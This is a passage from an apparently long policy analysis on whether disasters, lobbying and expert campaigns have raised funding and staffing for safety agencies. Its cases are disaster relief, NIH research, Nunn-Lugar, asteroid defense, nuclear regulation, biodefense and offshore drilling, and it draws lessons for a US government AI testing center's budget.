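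However, disaster relief is much easier to grant than a permanent budget increase. A single ambassador could declare a disaster and immediately release up to $25,000 under authority that Congress had already given. That relief was a one-time expense, while a tester's salary must be funded every year. The study is therefore better evidence about quick, discretionary decisions, such as NIST's director moving money to the center, than about lasting appropriations.

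Press coverage may also affect regular spending. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2010) found that federal spending is lower in areas where local newspapers cover their member of Congress less. But the study looked at attention to politicians rather than to problems, and the benefits of testing AI models do not go to any particular district.

### Voters reward relief but not preparation

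Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether voters reward governments for spending on disasters. They combined records of damage, federal spending and presidential election votes from 1988 to 2004 for more than 3,000 American counties. They compared each county with itself over time, so permanent differences between counties could not explain the results.

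When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, brought no detectable gain, even when agencies started and finished the work within one presidential term.

Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $7 of damage during a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The larger figure depends on assumptions about interest rates and how fast flood defenses wear out, and an additional project might prevent less damage than the average one. But preparedness would be a good investment even at a much lower return. The federal government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

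Voters seem to have rewarded money that people received directly, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Relief with shared benefits, such as clearing debris, won no votes. Government AI institutes prepare for harm and pay nobody directly, so a president should not expect to gain votes by expanding one.

The center could still grow, since the federal government spent some money on preparedness even without an electoral reward. Engineers have decades of records of flood damage, but nobody has comparable records of the harm that model testing has prevented, so the estimated return of $15 does not apply to AI.

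A disaster can make voters value preparedness for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The fall is exaggerated because the first question allowed two answers and the second only one, but Downs would have expected a decline. By then Congress had provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control, so the decline in concern came too late to prevent that funding.

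Frightening events alone may not change people's minds about spending on prevention. *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (Route Fifty, 2021) describes research suggesting that people oppose such spending because they lack information about its benefits, not because they haven't experienced a disaster. If the same is true of AI, advocates might gain more support by explaining what testers have found and fixed than by waiting for another incident.

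### Patients' groups and medical research

Patient groups have an aim closer to that of AI safety advocates, because they want the government to fund specialized research year after year. In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Best studied 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. For each disease, she compared the number of advocacy groups and their lobbying spending with later research funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The number of groups grew from about 400 to over 1,000 in those years, according to the University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*.

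Best found that each $1,000 spent on lobbying for a disease was associated with a $25,000 increase in research money the following year. #MEAction's *Research* (2018), a fundraising appeal by a group for people with the chronic illness ME, quoted a donor who hoped her gift would multiply 25 times, though Best had measured lobbying, not donations. One reader replied that federal money for ME had recently fallen. The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013) quoted the science writer Virginia Hughes, who cautioned that it is impossible to separate cause from effect in this correlation. Patients' groups may lobby harder when a scientific advance has already made funding more likely.

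At Best's ratio, $680,000 of lobbying would bring the center the $17 million it is waiting for. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2024 coalition letter, each spend several times that $680,000 on lobbying every year, though on many subjects. A lack of lobbying money among the center's supporters is therefore unlikely to explain its small budget.

Lobbying also changed how people argued about the research budget. In 1984 Rose Kushner, a breast cancer campaigner, complained that NIH was spending about $11,000 per AIDS patient and $400 per breast cancer patient, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds* (2012). Other groups made similar comparisons, and Best found that funding began to follow each disease's death toll more closely. Stigmatized diseases, such as lung cancer, still got less than expected from their death tolls.

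The link between need and money has still stayed weak. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens* (2024) found that, excluding HIV, even the best measure, years of healthy life lost, explained only about 13 percent of the variation in funding. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (2011) found that diseases with unusually generous funding generally still had it a decade later, while most neglected ones remained neglected. If AI institutes are similar, the £100 million Britain gave its taskforce and the $10 million ceiling Congress set could affect the institutes' budgets for many years.

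Whether the wider budget is growing also matters. Best, in *Illnesses as Interests*, found that gains for one disease tended to spill over to others, contrary to some critics' fear that well-organized patients would take money from everyone else. But Healio (2012) quoted her as saying that NIH's budget was "expanding rapidly" in the years she studied, and Best (2019), in *Budget Battles*, found that disease campaigns did best at such times. NIST's laboratory funding is shrinking slightly, so supporters of the center are more likely to meet resistance from other scientists.

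Hegde and Sampat (2015), in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, used data on 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008 to examine how the influence works. Diseases with more lobbying also had more "soft earmarks", passages in congressional documents that encourage NIH to study a disease without requiring it to. NIH seemed to respond by inviting research proposals on those diseases, while grants for researchers' own ideas did not change in the same way. According to NYU's Stern business school, which publicized the study, lobbying and earmarks together affected about 3 to 15 percent of NIH's new spending on rare diseases. Lobbying worked better when it coincided with a scientific advance or a rise in deaths, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

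This is probably the most useful of the four studies for understanding the US center, because Congress steers NIST in much the same way, through the explanatory statement that sets the center's funding ceiling. An agency that follows such language may do more than the law requires. But NIH can respond to a soft earmark by announcing a grant competition, while the center would have to fill government posts.

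Patients and their families are also natural campaigners. AI testing has no equivalent group, and neither do some diseases. *Advocacy's Power and the Disease Olympics* (Hughes, 2013) describes a 2007 conversation between Representative Anna Eshoo and a friend with pancreatic cancer, a disease with which only 6 percent of patients lived more than five years after diagnosis. When Eshoo asked why she had never heard from anyone about the disease, he told her, "Because they're dead." The people whom a model test might save cannot organize either, because they will never know who they are. AI companies and nonprofits have to argue for the institutes instead, and legislators may reasonably wonder about their motives.

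### The bias in telling only the successful stories

Histories of how disasters change policy often start from a famous reform and work backward. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. After Hurricane Katrina, Californians approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, and the measure's supporters cited the hurricane on the ballot. These cases show that a disaster can lead to action, but not how often, because few people write about disasters that changed nothing.

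Healy and Malhotra described what happened in California but also studied ordinary cases. Across more than 15,000 county-election pairs, greater damage led to more relief but had no detectable effect on preparedness spending. Someone who knew only about Katrina would have expected preparedness spending to rise.

Suppose researchers follow a group of agencies through 20 alarming events and 80 quiet periods. Budgets rise after 6 of the events and in 24 of the quiet periods, or 30 percent in both cases, so the events made no difference. But if an author describes only the 6 events that preceded an increase, budgets will seem to rise after 100 percent of events. The same bias arises when people call an event "focusing" only after a reform follows it.

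To avoid this, researchers would have to choose the events before looking at the budgets, for example by harm done or amount of coverage. They would have to include events after which nothing changed, and compare all the events with quiet periods at the same agencies and with similar agencies that had no event. They would also need to know what the government had already planned. If Congress gives the US center $27 million in 2027, the incidents of July 2026 will look like the cause, although the president requested that sum before they happened.

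A study should also measure success less by budget-day announcements than by the money and technical staff in place two or three years later, minus whatever came from neighboring programs. Otherwise it would count a rescue package as a success even if the finance ministry later quietly reversed it.

Comparing incidents that happen just before a government settles its budget with those that happen just after could help isolate an event's effect on funding. The timing of the Olympics allowed a similar comparison for disaster relief. Most accidents happen independently of the budget schedule, so the two groups should be alike in other respects, and a consistent difference in funding would be good evidence that alarm affects budgets while it is fresh. There are too few government AI institutes for such a comparison, so researchers would have to use older agencies that guard against other dangers,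 including those that never grew.

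## Have expert campaigns moved public budgets before?

In the early 1990s, two groups of American specialists proposed public spending on dangers that had not yet done great harm. One group worried about who would control nuclear weapons in a collapsing Soviet Union, and the other about asteroids that might hit the Earth. The nuclear specialists got a law within a month of briefing its Senate sponsors, but the asteroid specialists waited about 18 years for a substantial budget.

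### Securing Soviet nuclear weapons

In August 1991, Communist hardliners detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, for three days but failed to take power. The attempted coup made Americans worry that the Soviet Union would soon break up and that its nuclear weapons, materials or expertise would fall into the wrong hands, according to *The Nunn-Lugar program*.

Specialists were already working on the problem. They wanted the US Defense Department to help the Soviet Union and its successor states secure and destroy their weapons. The Commonwealth Club, a public affairs forum in California, traces this idea to 1990–91, when Ashton Carter of Harvard and William Perry of Stanford led a team from both universities. The Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, provided most of the team's funding.

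| Date in 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19–21 August | The coup fails |
| Autumn | Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin propose letting the Pentagon spend $1 billion on aid to the Soviet Union |
| 13 November | Nunn and Aspin withdraw the proposal |
| November | Carter and his Harvard colleagues publish their study, *Soviet Nuclear Fission* |
| 19 November | Carter, Perry and Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brief Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar |
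| 21 November | Carter briefs a larger group of senators over breakfast |
| 25 November | The Senate approves a new proposal by 86 votes to 8 |
| 12 December | President George H. W. Bush signs it into law |

Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Aspin chaired its House counterpart. Their proposal covered food and medicine as well as weapons, so opponents could attack it as foreign aid during an American recession. They withdrew it a week after a Democrat won a Senate election in Pennsylvania by promising to put problems at home first.

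The second proposal was limited mostly to weapons and cost less than half as much. It also had a Republican sponsor, Lugar, who was respected on foreign policy. According to the U.S. Department of War, the senators attached it to a bill that Congress needed to pass anyway to carry out a treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

### The coup or the experts?

The coup cannot explain why the Senate passed the second proposal but not the first, because both came after it. Nunn had to withdraw his first plan in mid-November, 12 weeks after the coup, and a narrower plan won 86 votes 12 days later.

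The specialists' briefings may be one reason for the change, but the bill's cost, purpose and sponsors also changed in those 12 days. Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* concludes that foundation-funded research played a significant role in convincing Nunn, Lugar and their colleagues that the matter was urgent. This is more plausible for the colleagues than for Nunn, who had already tried to pass a bill before the November briefings. The report does not settle how much the research shaped the details of the law. However, Carter helped the senators' staff draft it, so the specialists probably influenced its content as well as the vote.

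But the specialists had been developing their idea since 1990, and Congress passed nothing until the Soviet Union was visibly collapsing. The coup probably made Congress willing to consider spending on its old enemy's weapons, and the specialists helped two senators find a version of the idea that could pass.

Most of the evidence for the specialists' role comes from sources with a reason to emphasize it. Carter was a senior defense official when he later described the program's origins, and Open Philanthropy itself funds policy research. The dates and votes are more reliable than recollections of why senators changed their minds.

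### From permission to spending

The law let the Pentagon move up to $400 million from its existing budget, but Congress did not add any money. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that later criticized the program, the sum had to come from operations and maintenance accounts. Those accounts pay for things such as training and repairs, so money spent on dismantling Soviet missiles left less for American forces. The $400 million was a maximum, like the US center's $10 million.

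The Pentagon spent little of the money in the first year. President Bush's administration had not asked for the program, and officials had to find the funds, notify Congress, and negotiate agreements with newly formed governments. The United States and Russia signed their main agreement in June 1992. Some of the Pentagon's authority to transfer money expired unused.

Spending became easier after Congress began to appropriate money directly for the program in fiscal 1994. By then, the people who had proposed it were running it. Aspin had become defense secretary in 1993, with Perry as his deputy and Carter as the assistant secretary responsible for the program. Perry succeeded Aspin in 1994. Few advocates get to carry out their own proposal, so the program's survival is weak evidence of what a good briefing can achieve by itself.

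The program then received roughly $300 million to $500 million a year for most of the next two decades. The Pentagon still runs it and has extended it to biological and chemical threats and to countries outside the former Soviet Union.

### Searching for asteroids

Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them within about 30 million miles of Earth's orbit. An impact by an object more than a kilometer across could affect the whole planet's climate, but such impacts are extremely rare. An object 140 meters or more across could devastate a region.

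In 1989 an asteroid passed unexpectedly close to the Earth, and the next year Congress asked NASA to study how to find others. NASA held a workshop of specialists, who published their proposal, the Spaceguard Survey, in January 1992. They concluded that a thorough search could find most objects larger than a kilometer within a decade. The network of six telescopes they proposed would have cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, but Congress did not pay for it.

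The table shows the budget before and after the main events. Most of the figures come from *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014), an audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog.

| Event | Response in Congress | Yearly budget before | Yearly budget after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard report, January 1992 | No money | No dedicated program | No dedicated program |
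| Comet hits Jupiter, July 1994 | House committee requests a ten-year search | No dedicated program | None until 1998, then about $4 million |
| Astronomers discover the asteroid Apophis, 2004 | Law sets a goal for smaller objects, 2005 | About $4 million | About $4 million until 2009 |
| President Obama plans to send astronauts to an asteroid, 2010 | Approves an increase | $4 million in 2009 | About $20 million, 2011–2013 |
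| Meteor explodes over Chelyabinsk, February 2013 | Hearings, and another increase | $20.5 million in 2013 | $40 million in 2014 |

Pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter over several days and left dark marks visible from Earth. Astronomers had predicted the collision more than a year earlier, so legislators had time to prepare. Within weeks of the impact, the House Science Committee asked NASA to find, within ten years, all large objects that cross the Earth's orbit. The committee's chairman, George Brown, had long taken an interest in asteroids, but the Spaceguard specialists had proposed much the same search two years earlier.

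NASA did not open a program office until 1998, the year Hollywood released two films about impacts, *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact*. The program's budget of about $4 million a year was less than half what the specialists had wanted for running costs alone. But the funding continued, and by 2014 it had helped astronomers find about 95 percent of the objects larger than a kilometer, a substantial gain in safety.

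In 2004 astronomers discovered Apophis, which for a few days seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. The following year, Congress gave NASA a much harder goal: to find 90 percent of objects at least 140 meters across by 2020. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, had sponsored the measure, which Congress named after Brown. But Congress provided no money for it (Dreier 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*), and the search budget stayed at about $4 million for years. By April 2025 NASA had found only about 45 percent of these objects.

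### Did Chelyabinsk raise the budget?

On 15 February 2013, a meteor about 18 meters across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, breaking windows and injuring more than 1,000 people. SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* says the explosion spurred interest in asteroids, but that funding had already risen substantially under Obama.

The increase from $4 million to $20 million came two years before the Chelyabinsk explosion, so the explosion cannot have caused it. In early 2010 the Obama administration canceled a plan to return astronauts to the Moon and proposed flexible missions to several destinations, including asteroids. NASA asked for five times as much money to search for asteroids, partly because it needed to find one worth visiting.

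The rise to $40 million is harder to explain. The president proposed it in April 2013, two months after the explosion, and the House Science Committee had held a hearing on asteroids in between. But a president's budget takes most of a year to prepare, and NASA again justified the increase by its plans for astronauts. Its Asteroid Redirect Mission was meant to capture a small asteroid and move it into orbit around the Moon. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG* attributed the growth since 2009 partly to that mission and partly to the goal Congress had set in 2005.

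Chelyabinsk may still have made Congress more willing to approve the money. It may also have helped indirectly, through an audit of the asteroid program that NASA's inspector general began seven months after the explosion. The audit report described the damage on its first page. According to NASA OIG's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*, the audit gave officials the justification they needed to create a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. The auditors were assessing their own influence, but the timing is consistent with their account.

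Dreier, who directs space policy at the Planetary Society, an advocacy group, reviewed 15 years of NASA budgets. In *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, he summed up the pattern as "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding." The asteroid record supports him fairly well. Near misses and impacts led to studies, goals and hearings, but funding came when asteroid searches helped NASA do something it already wanted to do. There were so few events, though, that one different decision in 2013 could have changed the pattern.

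The Trump administration canceled the Asteroid Redirect Mission in 2017, and no astronaut has visited an asteroid, but funding for asteroid searches continued. A budget increase can therefore outlast the project that justified it, which is encouraging for British officials who have funded AI testing through packages meant for economic growth.

### The budget since 2014

Most of the later growth paid for two spacecraft. The first, DART, deliberately hit a small asteroid in September 2022 and changed its orbit. Congress began adding money for DART in 2017 without a request from NASA, and Maryland's members probably encouraged this. The Johns Hopkins laboratory that built the spacecraft is in Maryland and needed new work after finishing several other missions. By 2019 planetary defense had its own line in NASA's budget, with about $150 million a year.

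The second spacecraft, NEO Surveyor, is a space telescope that should complete the search Congress ordered in 2005. Its designers repeatedly lost NASA's competitions for planetary science missions because judges compared it with projects that promised more scientific discoveries. It went ahead only after asteroid defense had its own budget. The US center faces similar competition inside NIST.

| Fiscal year | NEO Surveyor | Other asteroid defense | Status |
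|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $255.7 million | $41.0 million | Final operating plan |
| 2026 | $266.3 million | $38.0 million | President's request |
| 2026 | $300.0 million | No verified figure | Enacted |
| 2027 | At least $283.7 million | No verified figure | House committee's bill |
| 2028 | $37.1 million | $44.0 million | Projection made in 2025 |

The 2024 figures, the 2026 request and the 2028 projection come from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* gives the enacted amount for 2026, and SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* gives the House committee's figure for 2027. A bill from the summer of 2025 would have provided $341 million in total, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2025). After NEO Surveyor's $300 million, that would again have left $41 million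 for everything else.

Total funding for asteroid defense rose sevenfold from 2014 to 2024, but without the telescope it was about the same in both years. The categories may not match exactly, but after inflation the money excluding the telescope probably bought about a quarter less in 2024.

Much of that increase is also temporary. The administration expected total funding to fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81.0 million in 2028, mainly because NASA will have finished building NEO Surveyor. Funding normally falls once a spacecraft is built, but NASA has no further mission planned to find or deflect asteroids. The president's 2027 request protects telescopes close to launch while cutting research funding across NASA, according to The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December 2026.

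### One full-time employee

In 2014 one person at NASA headquarters ran the near-Earth object program. He oversaw 64 grants, contracts and other awards in 2013, and he told auditors that he needed at least four to six full-time positions. NASA agreed to work out how many staff the program required.

Eleven years later, the office that replaced the program still had only one full-time civil servant, helped by one contractor, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). Fewer than ten other employees worked for it part of their time. The office had briefly been larger, before its first head retired in 2025. Between the two audits, the budget grew from $40 million to about $300 million.

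These counts leave out most of the people who look for asteroids. In 2014 NASA also paid for six people at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, six at a center in Massachusetts that collects sightings, and teams at several observatories. NASA could expand the search by giving these groups more money, without hiring anyone at headquarters.

But the shortage of managers affected how well NASA spent the money. The auditors found that the program had used grants for some work that should have been under contract, and the grants gave NASA less control over the results. The manager said he lacked the staff for the formal contracting process. In 2013 he also awarded $6.5 million over five years to a search team whose ability to find asteroids had fallen steeply.

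Public support did not solve the staffing problem either. In a 2023 Pew survey cited by the auditors, six in ten Americans said monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. In December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid whose estimated chance of hitting the Earth rose for several weeks before astronomers ruled out a collision. The asteroid made headlines worldwide, but by May the office was down to one full-time employee.

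NIST plans to spend most of the US center's proposed budget increase on things other than staff, which creates a milder form of the same risk. The center needs its own specialists more than NASA's office does, because few outside teams can test unreleased models on classified subjects.

### What the two campaigns share

Both groups had a workable proposal before the events that people remember, as the idea of a policy window would predict. Both also found sponsors on the committees responsible for the subject: Nunn and Lugar for nuclear weapons, and Brown and later Rohrabacher for asteroids. In both cases, the first law or request from Congress came with no new money.

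The asteroid specialists probably waited so much longer because their threat was less urgent. The Soviet Union was collapsing that winter, while nobody could say in which century a large asteroid would arrive. Nunn also chaired the committee that wrote the Pentagon's annual policy bill, and the asteroid specialists had no comparable supporter in the Senate. Cost does not explain the delay, because running their telescopes would have taken less than 0.1 percent of NASA's budget in 1992, while the $400 million for Soviet weapons was a little over 0.1 percent of the Pentagon's.

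Funding for asteroid defense took a long time to grow, which may be some comfort to people who hope for a bigger US center. In 2009, 17 years after the Spaceguard report, asteroid defense still received only about $4 million a year, and an observer could reasonably have called the campaign a failure. The center's appropriation has been flat for only three years. But waiting for it to grow would be a poor strategy if the most dangerous AI systems arrive within a few years.

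The main objection to learning from these campaigns is that people remember them because they succeeded. Open Philanthropy studied Nunn-Lugar as an example of what foundations can achieve, and Dreier began with a budget that had grown more than fortyfold. Neither looked for equally good proposals that failed. The same selection bias distorts histories of disasters.

Such accounts can miss that a campaign with expert support and wide publicity can still fail, as one in the same field did. In 2012 the B612 Foundation, a nonprofit founded by astronauts and scientists, set out to raise about $450 million from donors to build Sentinel, a space telescope that would search for asteroids. The foundation had respected experts and a detailed design, and NASA agreed to provide technical support. Eight months after the announcement, the meteor explosion over Chelyabinsk brought the project worldwide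 publicity.

B612 raised only a small fraction of the money. NASA ended the agreement in 2015 because the foundation had missed its deadlines, and Sentinel was never built. Sentinel depended on donors rather than legislators, so its failure is limited evidence about public budgets. But NASA's own telescope, NEO Surveyor, was designed for much the same job and eventually got more than a billion dollars. Both teams faced the same danger and benefited from the same explosion, but NEO Surveyor's supporters worked within an agency that already had a budget, a legal duty to find asteroids and allies in Congress, while B612 had to persuade each donor separately.

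## Do accidents and attacks enlarge the agencies that guard against them?

Accidents and attacks have often brought more money to the agencies that guard against them, but the money has not always paid for lasting jobs. Spending on American nuclear regulation rose by two-thirds in the four years after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The federal health department's biodefense budget grew tenfold within a year of the 2001 anthrax letters. But the American nuclear regulator shrank after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, the offshore oil regulator could hire but had to compete with oil companies for engineers.

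These are some of the best-known disasters of the past 50 years, so they probably overstate what an ordinary accident does for a budget.

### Three Mile Island

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, was then four years old, and its spending was already rising fast. The spending figures in the table come from OpenTheBooks, which publishes government spending records.

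| Fiscal year | NRC spending | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | $180 million | – |
| 1977 | $231 million | +28% |
| 1978 | $271 million | +17% |
| 1979 | $309 million | +14% |
| 1980 | $378 million | +22% |
| 1981 | $417 million | +10% |
| 1982 | $442 million | +6% |
| 1983 | $515 million | +17% |

Spending grew by about 20 percent a year in the three years before fiscal 1980 and about 14 percent a year in the four years starting that year. After inflation, it rose only about 20 percent in total from 1979 to 1983. But the jump in 1980 looks like a response to the accident, because growth had been slowing until then.

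The NRC also used the accident to defend jobs it had already requested. In a letter to Senator J. Bennett Johnston, it argued against losing 108 new positions for fiscal 1980. Eighty-five of them were for the office that reviews reactors, which would have to do most of the work arising from the accident. By the time the NRC asked for more money for 1980, mainly because of Three Mile Island, Congress had already given it 146 positions in that year's appropriation and let it redirect some of its 1979 money.

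President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its members blamed people and organizations more than equipment. They found that the plant's operators were poorly trained, and that the NRC concentrated on licensing new reactors and gave too little attention to the safety of those already running. They doubted that the NRC could do its job with its existing organization, staff and attitudes, and wanted a single administrator to replace its five commissioners. A Senate and a House subcommittee discussed the findings at a joint hearing on 31 October 1979 (U.S. Congress, *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident*, 1979). Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chair more power.

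One staffing change has lasted. The NRC had begun stationing inspectors permanently at some plants before the accident, and it extended the practice afterward. In fiscal 2020 it still had at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant.

Nuclear companies also created their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in December 1979. It sends experienced plant staff to examine other companies' plants and reports the results privately to the plants' managers. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. The independent committee that AI companies have proposed could work similarly, but the nuclear institute works alongside a regulator that can shut down a plant, while the US center has no power to shut down a model.

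The accident also reduced the supply of specialists. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Aggressively Expands Headcount* (Testa, 2009), the industry hired so little over the next two decades that university programs in nuclear engineering mostly disappeared. A disaster can therefore increase a regulator's need for experts while discouraging students from entering the field.

### Fukushima

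In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami in Japan caused meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed its rules and ordered American plants to prepare for losing power and cooling for long periods. It did this without a larger staff. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2013) requested 3,919 full-time equivalents for fiscal 2014, 57 fewer than in the 2012 budget. Its *Congressional Budget Justification* for fiscal 2022 requested 2,879, 28 percent fewer than in 2012.

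The NRC had grown before Fukushima because it expected companies to build many new reactors. Most of those reactors were never built (Schneidmiller, 2020, *NRC Requests Small Budget Plus-Up for 2021*). Between 2014 and March 2019, the NRC cut more than 700 full-time-equivalent positions and $130 million from its budget (NRC, 2019).

The expected workload seems to have mattered more than alarm in this case. The NRC could probably also give much of the Fukushima work to people it had hired to license new reactors. Congress may have been less inclined to spend money on the accident because it happened in another country. Fukushima is therefore a weaker test than Three Mile Island, but it shows that an agency can take on new safety work after a disaster and still lose posts.

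### The anthrax letters

A few weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and news organizations. The spores infected 22 people and killed five, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review of research at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID).

Officials had been preparing for such an attack since the late 1990s. President Clinton reportedly read a novel about bioterrorism in 1998 and pushed for a stockpile of medicines (Sharfstein and Lurie, 2023, *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*). But the large increase in funding came after the letters. Biodefense funding at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rose from $294 million in fiscal 2001 to $2.9 billion in 2002, then to about $4 billion a year, according to a White House chart.

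The increase lasted. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, put the department's biodefense spending at $3.9 billion in fiscal 2012. Inflation had reduced its value by about a fifth since the mid-2000s, but it was still many times the 2001 level. Excluding a large fund for buying medicines, civilian biodefense spending across all agencies stayed between about $5.5 billion and $6 billion a year from 2006 to 2013.

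These totals depend partly on how programs are labeled. Sell and Watson calculated that 88 percent of the money proposed for 2014 was for programs that also had other purposes, such as basic research on infectious diseases. Having several purposes may have helped the programs survive, since a hospital that can treat many casualties is useful after a hurricane as well as a biological attack. The overlap also makes the growth of biodefense itself harder to measure. Watson and Watson (2017) pointed out in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* that no federal office officially tracked health security spending as a whole.

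No verified yearly series exists for NIAID's share, but the institute expanded its research quickly. It funded at least 60 major biodefense projects between fiscal 2002 and 2004, including eight regional research centers and the construction of 11 secure laboratories.

Congress created Project BioShield in 2004 to buy vaccines and drugs against threats such as anthrax and smallpox. Companies had little reason to develop these products without a government buyer, so Congress provided $5.6 billion in advance to cover ten years, which gave companies more certainty than yearly appropriations would have.

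BioShield's funding became less secure when the ten years ended. A 2013 law authorized $2.8 billion for the next five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014). That would average $560 million a year, but the president requested only $250 million for the first year.

### What happened to the preparedness posts

The federal government also began giving state and local health departments yearly grants to prepare for emergencies. Many states used them to employ preparedness coordinators, who write emergency plans and run exercises. The grants also paid for epidemiologists, who track how diseases spread.

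State and territorial health departments had 2,580 epidemiologists in 2004, almost double the 1,366 counted about two years earlier, though fewer states had answered the first survey. Some of the growth displaced other work, as departments reported less capacity to track health problems unrelated to bioterrorism.

The grants then shrank. The main program lost more than 38 percent of its funding between fiscal 2005 and 2012, according to *Can Merging the Roles of Public Health Preparedness and Emergency Management Increase the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Emergency Planning and Response?* State and local grants totaled about $940 million in fiscal 2002, judging by Sell and Watson's figures. In 2024 the main program had $735 million, according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2025), a request for $1 billion by the advocacy group Trust for America's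 Health. After inflation, $735 million was worth less than half the 2002 amount.

The recession that began in late 2007 added to the damage because states and cities also cut their own spending. *Adapting to the Changing Climate* puts the losses at more than 52,200 state and local public health jobs. In 2011, 23 percent of local departments reduced or ended emergency preparedness services. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* attributes a similar loss of local jobs to cuts in federal grants, but those cuts cannot explain most of it because the grants paid for only a small part of the public health workforce.

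Surveys of state epidemiologists provide the best evidence of what happened to the specialists. State health departments had 10 percent fewer epidemiologists in 2009 than in 2006 (Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists [CSTE], 2026). *Assessment of Epidemiology Capacity in State Health Departments* (Hadler, Lampkins and colleagues, 2015) reported that the number had recovered by 2013 and was the highest since the surveys began. By 2017 it had risen another 22 percent, to 3,369.

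The number of epidemiologists assigned to preparedness had been declining since 2004, and it fell by 55 percent between 2013 and 2017, to about 118 full-time equivalents, according to *Assessment of Epidemiology Capacity in State Health Departments* (Arrazola, Binkin and colleagues, 2018). Over the same four years, states added 487 infectious disease positions.

Arrazola and colleagues suggest that some people moved from preparedness to infectious disease posts as federal money shifted. This would explain why the share of states reporting substantial preparedness capacity fell only from 69 percent before the drop to 67 percent after it. The states were judging themselves, but the explanation is plausible because the jobs require similar skills. Counting posts by label may therefore exaggerate losses of expertise, and also gains when a new label is introduced.

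The number of state epidemiologists had risen again by 2021, to 4,136, mainly because of work on COVID-19 (Arrazola and Auer, 2022, *Assessment of Epidemiology Capacity in State Health Departments*).

### Deepwater Horizon and the competition for engineers

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. A month earlier, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned that the Interior Department struggled to hire and keep staff to oversee offshore drilling.

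At the time, a single Interior Department agency sold drilling leases, collected money from oil companies and inspected their rigs. The department broke it up. Since October 2011, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management has handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement has handled permits and inspections. A separate office collects the money.

Michael Bromwich, who led the agency during the transition, wanted 30 more inspectors and 30 more engineers. The Press Herald reported that he received 555 applications for those posts and some summer internships, including 131 from students. The spill had clearly made people interested in the work, but Bromwich worried that lower government pay would make it harder to hire the best applicants.

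The pay gap widened after the accident. These averages for petroleum engineers, in 2012 dollars, come from GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2014).

| Year | Federal government | Private companies | Extra pay in private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $92,931 | $123,435 | 33% |
| 2007 | $100,798 | $134,608 | 34% |
| 2010 | $97,300 | $145,220 | 49% |
| 2012 | $96,920 | $161,050 | 66% |

High prices and new technology had led to more drilling, so oil companies were hiring just when regulators needed more people. AI institutes have the same problem. As companies invest more money in powerful models, governments need to do more testing, and the companies can offer the testers more.

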